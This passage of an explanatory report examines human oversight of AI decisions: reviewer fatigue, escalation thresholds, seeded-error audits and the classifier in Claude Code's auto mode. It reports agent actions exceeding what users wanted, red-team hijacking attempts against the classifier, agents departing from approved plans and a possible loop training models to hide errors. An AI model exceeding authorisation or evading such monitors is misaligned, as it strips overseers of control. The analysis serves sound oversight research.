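The simplest alternative explanation is that the agents' code got better. All four agents with enough reviews for separate analysis received updates during 2025. Better code would lead careful reviewers to approve more often, request fewer changes and write fewer comments, without changing how they reviewed human-written code. The researchers did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

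The fall in comments doesn't show whether reviewers put in less effort. Reviewers usually comment because they found something to discuss, so someone who reads every line of a faultless change may write nothing. Reviewers also have less to complain about when they approve a change than when they send it back, so the strong relationship between approvals and comments could arise without any loss of effort.

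The records show only the time from submission to review, not the time spent reviewing, which would be more informative. The median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, most of which was probably waiting. A growing backlog could explain that increase. It might also have left reviewers with less time for each change, in which case overload would be part of the explanation. The size of the changes stayed much the same, but size doesn't measure quality.

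Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is the best argument that better code did not cause the rise in approval. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers and found that approval tended to rise with experience for 65% of them, but with the date for only 46%. If updates to the agents had caused the change, the date should have mattered more. But the two effects are hard to separate, because the date and the number of past reviews rise together for every reviewer, and half the people in the study had no more than about 17 reviews. People may also learn which tasks an agent does well and give it more of those, so the code they review would improve with their experience even if the agent stayed the same.

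Tracking the approved changes after release could help decide between the explanations. If reviewers had become careless, faults should turn up more often in the AI-written code they approved later. If the code had improved, faults should be no more common, and perhaps less so.

### Which cause the AI studies isolate

Neither study of AI oversight separates the effects of time on task, repetition and rarity. By the fiftieth prompt in Anthropic's experiment, a tester has worked longer, clicked through more similar prompts and seen 49 commands without the planted danger. Each of these could make the tester less likely to block the next dangerous command, and differences between testers could produce the same pattern.

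Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands before a long session could have tired them, so that kind of fatigue doesn't explain these approvals. The rarity of dangerous commands is a plausible reason, because each session contained only one planted command, but so are low stakes and habits that testers brought from other software. The experiment didn't vary how often dangerous commands appeared, so it can't test the effect of rarity.

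Time on task is unlikely to be the main cause of the trend in the GitHub study. Reviewers' records spanned up to 178 days, with nights and weekends between reviews, and a vigilance decrement should reverse after a break. The remaining possible causes are repetition, growing familiarity with code that is usually sound, a heavier workload and real improvement in the code, and the study does not separate them. Only a heavier workload or better code could raise approval without any decline in reviewers' willingness to look closely.

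The evidence that separates the effects of rarity, repetition and time on task therefore comes from outside AI oversight. It is strongest for rarity, because radiologists missed the same cancers more often when cancer was rare. The evidence on repetition comes from clinicians' records rather than an experiment. The classic findings on time on task come from tasks in which the signals disappear.

An experiment on permission prompts could test all three causes. Each tester would answer 60 prompts, so that fast and slow testers contributed equally to the early and late results, and a dangerous prompt would appear at a random position. Some testers would take a break halfway through, and better detection after it would point to time on task. Others would see varied prompts instead of near-identical ones, and better detection among them would point to repetition. A third group would see ten dangerous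 commands instead of one, and better detection in that group would point to rarity. The researchers would also need to count the safe commands that testers rejected, because people who expect more danger may reject more of everything.

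## Setting the threshold when reviewers tire

The example of 1,000 cases a day has so far assumed that reviewers are 90% accurate however many cases they receive. Suppose instead that they are 90% accurate when they handle 100 cases a day but average 80% when they handle 300.

Escalating 300 cases now leaves 74 errors, 14 by the AI and 60 by reviewers, and costs 1,780. Escalating only the 100 least confident cases leaves 64 errors and costs 1,380. The best escalation rate therefore falls from 30% to 10%.

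The site pays for 200 extra reviews that add 10 errors overall. The AI would get 40 of those 200 cases wrong, and reviewers who are 80% accurate also get 40 wrong. The added errors come from the other 100 cases, where the heavier load raises the reviewers' errors from 10 to 20.

Reviewing 300 cases has a total cost no higher than reviewing 100 only if reviewers make at most 40 errors on the 300, an accuracy of at least about 86.7%. If accuracy is lower, reviewing 100 has the lower total cost. A load between the two may be better than either. For example, if accuracy fell steadily from 90% at 100 cases to 86.7% at 300, reviewing 200 would have a total cost of about 1,347.

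A site can't find the best caseload by putting its reviewers' latest accuracy into the threshold formula, because the threshold can swing back and forth. When reviewers are 90% accurate, the formula gives a threshold of 0.85, and they get 300 cases. At that load their accuracy drops to 80%, so the formula gives 0.75, and they get only 100. Their accuracy then recovers, and the threshold goes back to 0.85.

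### What one more case costs the others

The formula goes round in circles because it treats the reviewers' error rate e as fixed, when e depends on the number of cases n that the threshold sends them. Let s be the amount by which one more case raises the average error rate. The extra case brings its own risk of error, e, and adds about n × s errors across the whole load. A load-aware threshold subtracts both:

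escalate if q < 1 − c/L − e − n × s

If accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% at 100 cases to 80% at 300, s is 0.0005. At 100 cases a day, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.80, so cases at 0.80 fall just short of being worth adding. At 300 a day, each additional case causes 0.20 errors of its own and 0.15 among the other cases, and the threshold drops to 0.60.

Which cases are affected depends on the cause of the damage. If reviewers tire as the day goes on, a trivial case in the morning leaves less attention for a serious one in the afternoon. If they have too little time, they spend less of it on each case.

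Even a reviewer who never tires may give each case less scrutiny when the queue is long. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people who check AI output while other work waits. In the model, the chance that an error survives falls with checking time, but each extra minute helps less than the last. Suppose an unchecked answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, checking can't reduce this below 5%, and each minute of checking halves the remaining risk above 5%. The risk is then about 18% after one minute and 11% after two. As the queue grows, a minute spent on one answer delays more people, so a rational reviewer skips the low- and medium-risk answers and spends less time on the rest. Some of the missed errors come back as repair work, which makes the queue longer.

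### When more review means more errors

The table shows total errors as the site escalates more cases, starting with the least confident. It assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line between 100 and 300 cases and then stays at 80%.

| Cases escalated | Errors if reviewers stay 90% accurate | Accuracy if reviewers tire | Errors if reviewers tire | Cost if reviewers tire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
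| 0 | 94 | – | 94 | 1,880 |
| 100 | 64 | 90% | 64 | 1,380 |
| 200 | 54 | 85% | 64 | 1,480 |
| 300 | 44 | 80% | 74 | 1,780 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 200 | 5,000 |

In both columns, errors fall and then rise. Without fatigue, they rise because reviewers start taking cases on which the AI is more accurate. With fatigue, the minimum is higher and comes at about 150 cases instead of 300. Because errors eventually rise even without fatigue, a site that finds this pattern in its own records can't conclude from it that its reviewers are tired.

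The curve is not always U-shaped. If reviewers were 99.5% accurate at 300 cases a day and still 99% accurate at 1,000, full review would leave the fewest errors, because they would be more accurate than the AI even on its most confident cases. Reviewers who are less than 60% accurate when fresh add errors from the first case. If the site hires more reviewers as the queue grows, each person's load stays the same and fatigue doesn't affect the curve.

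### A simulated reviewer of agent commands

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this problem for coding agents. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, many of them chosen to be difficult: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous one was

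r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer's accuracy is 100% for the first C actions, then falls by two percentage points with each further action, to a minimum of 20%.

| Capacity (actions) | Best escalation rate | Danger missed at that rate | Danger missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
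| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it in people. Missed danger rises at high escalation rates only because of that assumption, since a simulated reviewer who never tired would have caught everything. The simulation is useful for showing how much the assumption matters. When Turan analysed the same actions without fatigue and counted a wrongly allowed action from the "block" group as 50 times worse than a false alarm, escalating nearly everything gave the lowest total penalty.

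The order of the actions matters too. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly, the formula would give miss rates of about 61%, 52% and 36% under full escalation. Turan's figures are higher, probably because more of the dangerous actions came late, when the reviewer was tired.

With a capacity of 10, the best policy still sends the reviewer 80 actions, even though the reviewer catches only 20% of the danger in the last 30. Tired review is worthwhile in the simulation because the only alternative is to let the action run. A site that can refuse an action, or hold it until a reviewer is rested, may do better with a shorter queue.

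High volume is also a security risk, because an attacker can exploit a tired reviewer.

### A rule that counts the cases already reviewed

A reviewer is usually fresher on the tenth case than on the hundredth, but a single threshold for the whole day doesn't account for this. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a form of learning to defer that accounts for reviewers' fatigue.

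They model human accuracy w as a function of ρ, the number of cases the person has handled, with a warm-up followed by a decline:

w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ/a)², up to a cases

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − b))), after a cases

Accuracy starts at w₀, peaks after a cases and then falls towards w_base. The decline is half complete after b cases, and k sets how steep it is. One example curve, for a session of 200 cases, starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 cases, falls to 85% after 75 and levels off near 70%.

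FALCON chooses between the AI and the person based on the case and ρ, the number of cases sent to the person so far in the session. It learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct decision. Because each choice affects the person's accuracy later in the session, FALCON can learn to save the person for difficult cases. The count resets between sessions, as if the person had slept, but the model doesn't include breaks within a session.

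Zhang and colleagues also set lower and upper limits on the person's workload. To get coverage of about 40%, they require the person to handle between 55% and 65% of cases. During training, a penalty grows for as long as the workload is outside those limits. The limits apply to the average over many sessions, so a site that needs a strict daily maximum would have to enforce it separately.

The researchers tested FALCON on four sets of images against four methods that assume human accuracy stays constant. They report that FALCON was the most accurate at every level of coverage. On the two sets of microscope images, its advantage was clearest when the AI decided most cases. Averaged over all levels of coverage, its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.9 percentage points on colon tissue to 3.0 on everyday objects.

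The lead was also larger when reviewers tired faster. These figures are average accuracies on the everyday objects, after each method had trained on the relevant fatigue pattern.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly tires | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Tires at a normal rate | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires quickly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

When the person hardly tired, no split did better than having the person decide everything, because the person stayed above 80% accuracy and the AI was right on only 65% of these images. With normal or rapid fatigue, splits did better than either the person or the AI alone. In the running example, fatigue reduced the best human share from 30% to 10%, whereas here it changed the best choice from full human review to a split.

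All the people in these tests were simulated, and their errors did not depend on how difficult the image was. In one check, Zhang and colleagues used a published curve for radiologists, whose correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did best, but the individual decisions were still simulated. The model also treats every case as equally tiring. Escalated cases tend to be the hard ones, so real reviewers might tire sooner than the number of cases reviewed would suggest.

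### Sharing cases among people with fixed limits

An earlier method, DeCCaF, limits how many cases people receive but assumes that their accuracy doesn't change with the load. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces it for teams that review possible fraud. One model estimates how likely the AI is to be right on each case, and another does the same for each analyst. A third program then divides a batch of cases, such as a day's work, among the analysts and the AI to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's limit.

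Assigning a batch of cases together, rather than one at a time, avoids using the best analyst on cases that others handle nearly as well. Suppose Ana is right 95% of the time on case 1 and 90% on case 2, Ben is right 90% of the time on case 1 and 60% on case 2, and each can take one case. Software that assigns the cases in order, each to the most accurate analyst available, gives case 1 to Ana and case 2 to Ben, for an average accuracy of 77.5%. Swapping them raises the average to 90%.

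Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It outperformed the alternatives in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random. The analysts' limits can change from one batch to the next without retraining, which suits a team with holidays and changing shifts.

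However, the test required the AI and each of the nine analysts to take about a tenth of the cases, so it measured how well DeCCaF chose who should decide each case, not how many cases people should decide. A site could combine the two methods' ideas by setting each analyst's limit below the load at which their accuracy starts to fall.

### Ways to limit the load

A site whose reviewers tire can limit how many cases they receive, choose those cases more carefully, or spread them over more people.

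| Policy | What the site needs to know | What happens to cases above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed daily cap | The load at which accuracy starts to fall | The AI decides them, or they wait for the next day |
| Threshold that moves with the queue | The backlog, the cost of delay and how many cases each reviewer has handled | The AI decides more of them as the load grows |
| Ranking by expected benefit | The cost of an error, and the AI's and reviewers' error rates, for each type of case | The AI decides the lowest-ranked cases |
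| More reviewers | Accuracy at different loads per person, and the cost of staff | None, if the team is large enough |

A fixed cap is the simplest policy, and 100 cases a day would be right for the running example. But it works badly when the mix of cases changes. Suppose 200 cases arrive in one day with a confidence of 0.60. With a cap of 100, the AI decides half of them and the total cost is 1,100. If reviewers decided all 200 at 85% accuracy, the total would be 800. If the cap fills on a first-come basis, minor cases in the morning can also leave no room for a serious one in the afternoon. The site could reserve part of the cap or, if the cases can wait, collect and rank them.

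A moving threshold adapts to such changes. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) add the loss from delaying everyone else in the queue to the loss from each review. They prove that the best rule becomes more selective about which cases to send to reviewers as the backlog grows. With fresh reviewers in the running example, the AI should take over the cases at 0.80 once the delay from each extra review causes a loss greater than 1, and those at 0.60 once that loss exceeds 5.

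Wang and Rachev assume perfect reviewers who never tire, and name fatigue as a subject for future work. Fatigue matters because queue length doesn't measure it. A reviewer who has started approving everything without reading it will empty the queue quickly, and the rule will then send more cases. The threshold should therefore also depend on how many cases each person has handled, as it does in FALCON.

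*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) warns that people may get used to trusting the AI and start to rubber-stamp its decisions if it handles more cases whenever they are busy. It recommends recording every case the AI handled alone and auditing a sample. The site has to count those audits towards the limit.

The threshold may need to rise instead if the AI becomes less reliable. If its accuracy on the 200 cases at 0.80 fell to 60%, escalating only the original 100 would cost 2,180, while escalating all 300 would cost 1,780, even with tired reviewers.

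Ranking cases by the expected benefit of review makes better use of a limited number of reviews. That benefit is the AI's chance of error minus the reviewer's, multiplied by the cost of an error, minus the cost of the review. With the earlier figures for the discussion site, a spam report with a confidence of 0.60 has a benefit of 5 × (0.40 − 0.10) − 1, or 0.5. A threat with a confidence of 0.85 has a benefit of 50 × (0.15 − 0.04) − 1, or 4.5. Reviewers should see the threat first, even though the AI is more confident about it.

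The ranking can use disagreement between AI agents instead of a confidence score. *EviSearch* (2026) describes software in which two AI agents extract data from clinical trials and flag the table cells on which they disagree. Reviewing those cells, 15.6% of the total, raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%. Reviewing the same number of cells chosen at random raised it only to 93.0%.

A rule can also combine ranking with queue length. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) propose sending a post to a moderator only if the harm that a review would prevent outweighs the delay it would add for other posts. They estimate the harm from the type of post and how long people will keep viewing it, and the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The AI's decision stands for all other posts. In their simulations, this rule did much better than rules that ignored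 the queue. They too assume that moderators judge every post correctly, so a site with tired moderators would have to lower the estimated benefit of review to account for their errors.

A site can test such policies on past cases before adopting one. *QUEST* (2021) describes how Facebook simulated its review queues to choose thresholds for each market and queue. To account for fatigue, a simulation would also have to model how reviewers' accuracy changes with their workload.

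Sometimes no threshold is both safe and manageable for the team. Suppose the site's rules forbid the AI to decide any case when its confidence is below 0.85, leaving people to review 300 cases a day. If the team can finish only 250, the backlog grows by 50 a day until the site breaks its rule, hires more people or accepts fewer cases. Wang and Rachev prove that no policy avoids this once the minimum safe workload exceeds the team's capacity. Fatigue makes the limit stricter, because a team may finish 300 cases but review only 100 of them well.

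With three times as many reviewers, each person's load at 300 cases would be the same as it was at 100, and accuracy would stay at 90%. The daily cost would return to 1,180, including the labour for the extra reviews. That is 200 a day less than escalating 100 cases to the smaller team, so hiring is worthwhile if recruitment, training and idle time cost less than 200 a day.

Reviewers need some idle time to keep queues short. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, waiting time is proportional to b/(1 − b), where b is the share of time that reviewers are busy. That factor rises from 4 when they are busy 80% of the time to 19 at 95%. A team with just enough people for an average day will therefore have long queues, and its reviewers will feel pressure to hurry.

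## Checking that human review works, and what to change when it does not

The right threshold or daily cap depends on how accurate the reviewers are, which a site can learn only by testing them at work. The most useful measure is how many deliberately seeded errors they catch. The next most useful are their accuracy on real cases that someone else decides again and the AI's error rate on the cases it decided alone. Approval rates and response times are easier to collect but much harder to interpret.

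### Catch rates on seeded cases

The site knows the right answer to a seeded case, so it can see at once whether the reviewer found the error. If reviewers see the AI's answer, the site plants a wrong one. If their job is to approve actions, it plants a harmful action and makes sure approving it has no effect. The EDPS describes similar software for X-ray security checks, which adds fictional threats to the images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they found or missed one.

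Suppose the site adds four seeded errors to each day's queue, and over ten working days reviewers catch 30 of the 40. The catch rate is 75%, but 40 cases is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the catch rate, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from about 60% to 86%. With 120 caught out of 160, it would narrow to between 68% and 81%. If reviewers caught only 24 of the next 40, the drop from 75% to 60% could easily be chance. Forty cases spread over a team of four say almost nothing about any one person.

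A reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 40 errors, so the site also has to plant cases where the AI is right. Suppose it plants 40 of these and reviewers wrongly reject 4. In the running example, the AI is wrong on 80 of the 300 escalated cases. If each case has two possible answers, reviewers with these rates would correct 60 of the AI's errors and change 22 of its 220 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 42 errors instead of 80.

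Seeded cases can make reviewers look better than they are. Invented errors may be more obvious than real ones, and planting them makes errors more common, which also makes them easier to notice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests using past cases as well. The organisation works out the right answer without time pressure, then puts the case back in the queue at the normal workload. Comparing the two results shows which errors reviewers miss under pressure. The report, funded by the Australian government, offers this as advice to organisations that deploy AI agents but doesn't test it.

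Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed seeded error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. With a catch rate of 75%, though, reviewers normally miss one seeded error in four, so a run of misses is a better trigger than a single miss, which would usually be due to chance.

### Re-reviews and audits

Seeded cases contain only the errors that someone thought to include. A second reviewer can check real decisions by deciding a random sample of escalated cases again, with enough time and without seeing the first decision or the AI's answer. The EDPS distinguishes this from a sequential check, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision and may be swayed by it. When the two reviewers disagree, a third person can settle the case.

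Suppose the first reviewers were right on 170 of 200 cases, or 85%, with a confidence interval of 79% to 89%. That is below the 90% assumed in the running example, so the threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.80, and reviewing the 200 cases at 0.80 only just breaks even. If the reviewers' true accuracy is 79%, the AI should decide those cases. The estimate may also be too high, because nobody notices when both reviewers make the same mistake.

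Re-reviewing a random sample of cases is a poor way to find rare dangers. If one case in 1,000 is a serious threat, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. Seeded cases can test at any time whether reviewers catch such threats, which is the main reason to put them first.

When several AI agents work on one task, a reviewer may approve every step without understanding the whole. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a sample of finished work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. The organisation can then measure how accurate the reconstructions are and how long they take.

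Neither test covers the cases the AI decided alone, so the site also needs its random audit of those cases. An audit measures the error rate but corrects few errors. In the running example, the AI makes 14 errors a day on the 700 cases it decides. Auditing 5% of these cases finds about two errors every three days and leaves the rest uncorrected. The EDPS warns that the harm may already have happened when an audit finds an error, and that people outside the sample get no immediate remedy.

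It recommends auditing risky and low-confidence cases more heavily, and making sure the sample represents different groups of people. The site then has to weight each group's results by that group's audit rate.

### What approval rates and response times can show

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is not enough to tell excellent review from useless review. Suppose 1,000 requests include 20 dangerous ones, and two reviewers each reject 30 requests. Both have a 97% approval rate, but one could have rejected all 20 dangerous requests and the other none of them.

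| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 18 of 20 | 12 of 980 | 97% |
| Rejects 30 at random | About 1 of 20 | About 29 of 980 | 97% |

A site can learn more from its approval rate if it knows roughly how many requests are bad. If 10% are bad, a reviewer who approves 97% of all requests can catch at most 30% of the bad ones. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the officers deferred to the system or independently agreed with it.

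Long runs of approvals have the same limitation. A careful reviewer who approves 97% of requests has a 22% chance of approving 50 in a row. But in a queue of uncertain cases where a careful reviewer would reject 30% of the AI's answers, the chance of 20 approvals in a row is less than one in 1,000, so a run like that is a good reason to review the cases again.

Response times can reveal approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read anything. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays constant, or that don't grow as the agent's work becomes more complex. They propose checking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, but this idea is new and untested. Experience can make people faster without making them careless, so the site can use these signs only to decide where to look.

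Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers can also adapt to the monitoring. Someone who knows that the site flags approvals under ten seconds can wait ten seconds and approve without reading.

### Remedies for failing review

If the site records the circumstances in which reviewers miss seeded errors, the pattern can suggest what to change.

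| Reviewers miss more seeded errors | Change to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI's answer is visible | Ask for a first judgment before showing it | Limited, and depends on the task |
| Late in a session, but fewer after a break | Breaks and rotation | Laboratory evidence for breaks; rotation is only proposed |
| On prompts that repeat often | Fewer, larger decisions | Only proposed |
| When the problem is of a rare kind | Raise the share of real problems | Laboratory evidence, with more false alarms |
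| In all conditions, even when fresh | Put an automated check in front | One controlled comparison, plus weaker field data |

One possible change is to give reviewers fewer, larger decisions. Reviewing five plans for three minutes each takes 15 minutes, the same as answering ninety permission prompts in ten seconds each. Mitchell and colleagues propose letting an agent complete a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions as a whole. They don't test whether this catches more errors, and the higher rejection rate for plans in Claude Code doesn't show that it does.

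An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Reviewing a finished batch avoids that problem but comes too late if the agent has deleted something it can't restore, so irreversible actions still need their own check.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks and dividing long jobs into shifts. Mackworth found that half-hour breaks restored detection in people watching for brief signals, but this may not apply to reviewing requests that stay on the screen. The EDPS also mentions rotation, but as a way to keep auditors and review panels impartial rather than alert. Reviewers who rotate in may know less about the work, so a site should compare catch rates before and after introducing rotation.

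The EDPS reports that some radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's, and that this can reduce automation bias. It suggests the method for work that isn't urgent. A site that uses it also gets a record of each time a reviewer changed their answer after seeing the AI's. If reviewers switch to the AI's answer in 40 cases, and a re-review finds that 15 switches corrected an error and 25 introduced one, the site should stop showing reviewers the AI's answer.

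Asking reviewers to record their own answer takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may like systems less when the systems reduce over-reliance. It also doesn't suit permission prompts, because the developer has no answer of their own to record.

One possible change is to raise the share of problems in the review queue. Suppose 1,000 prompts include one dangerous command. If simple rules can safely approve 900 of the harmless ones, the share of dangerous commands among the remaining 100 rises from 0.1% to 1%. Adding ten seeded errors to those 100 raises the share of problems to 10%. In Wolfe's experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but increased false alarms. The EDPS recommends planted threats to keep X-ray screeners attentive but gives no figures for their effect.

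None of these changes will help reviewers who lack the authority to act. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change its classifications, but according to the EDPS they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo its actions where possible.

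### An automated check in front of the person

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check does not apply when the agent reads or searches files, which changes nothing, or edits files within the project, where version control lets the user review the edits. A classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project unless one of the user's narrower rules already allows them.

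The classifier is a language model. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it processes the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions.

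The classifier has to decide both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Asking the agent to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise it to delete the copies on a shared server. The default rules cover destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security and bypassing other people's review. Anthropic has since added a category of outbound data transfers that the classifier should never approve. To make one of these transfers, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

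When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. The trigger is therefore a count of blocked actions rather than a confidence score. Real problems are probably more common in these sessions than among ordinary prompts, but Anthropic doesn't report how well users handle them.

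The engineering post, from earlier in 2026, gives error rates for the version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | Actions | Classifier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' ordinary use | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

The 17% is only about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. The quick first answer alone would have missed 6.6% of the 52 but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

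Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would lead to about 8 correct blocks and 40 wrong ones. This is tolerable because a wrong block usually makes the agent retry once, while an unnecessary prompt uses up some of a person's attention.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Users know what they agreed to better than any classifier does, so actions that are clearly dangerous but may not be authorised would be good ones to escalate.

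Outside firms have tested newer versions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with deliberately malicious actions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so the test could have shown only a tiny benefit from auto mode for those models.

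### What the field data can and can't show

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of sessions under auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

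The percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 20 sessions in each contained serious harm. If the system flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions in either group.

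Anthropic also recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who follow that advice would choose manual approval for the work where serious damage is most likely. Manual approval also doesn't mean that someone saw every command. In June 2026, 48% of active command-line users had rules that let the agent run practically any code without a prompt. Anthropic doesn't say whether it excluded sessions with such rules.

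The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, though it gives no sign that auto mode is worse. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence, because the classifier and the testers judged the same commands.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise administrators will get an email before the change reaches their organisations.

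### Whether a person has to decide

If software catches far more dangerous actions than people do, asking people to approve each action can do more harm than good, because it slows the work and creates an appearance of safety. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes, and then blame the operator when something goes wrong.

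Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that making staff responsible for checking decisions does not ensure that they review them. From 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and the government sent debt notices based on the differences. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without a proper review.

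The case for human decisions rests partly on things that accuracy doesn't measure. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can punish an AI or hold it answerable, so a good record doesn't make it accountable in the way an employee is. People also need to be able to contest decisions. If a system is 98% accurate but wrongly refuses a benefit to the other 2% of applicants, those applicants need someone who can hear their case, explain the decision and change it.

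Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee fairness. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Those who received AI recommendations were no more likely to follow fair ones than unfair ones. Employees also tended to put the company's interests first.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that much human oversight is failing, but they want developers to support reviewers rather than replace them. They also see a risk in relying on better-trained models to make oversight unnecessary. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries without checking them, training could teach models to write more such summaries, making errors even harder to notice. They describe this feedback loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

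Much of the disagreement comes from treating accountability and case-by-case approval as the same thing. A named manager who doesn't approve each case can still answer for a threshold, its audit results and the decision to automate. People affected by a decision can get a human judgment by appealing. On the discussion site, a moderator with enough time could reconsider any removal that a user contests.

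Appeals can also fail. Someone threatened in a comment that the AI left up may not know there was a decision to contest, and an appeal can't undo a wrongful arrest. The case for having a person decide in advance is therefore strongest where the harm is serious and irreversible, especially when it falls on someone other than the system's user. Even then, the decision protects people only if the reviewer catches errors. A developer approving commands on their own computer needs an appeal much less, so accuracy should count for more.

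### EU rules and guidance

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in recruitment and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the legal text as amended in July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets those people understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

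The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the text defines as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. Reminding people to verify did not work in Skitka's flight simulator, which suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate, and in general it doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The oversight measures it requires must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where an organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers may waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

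If each of those two people caught 75% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would catch a given false match 94% of the time. But the same blurred photograph could mislead both, so the real figure would probably be lower.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses a system also has a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

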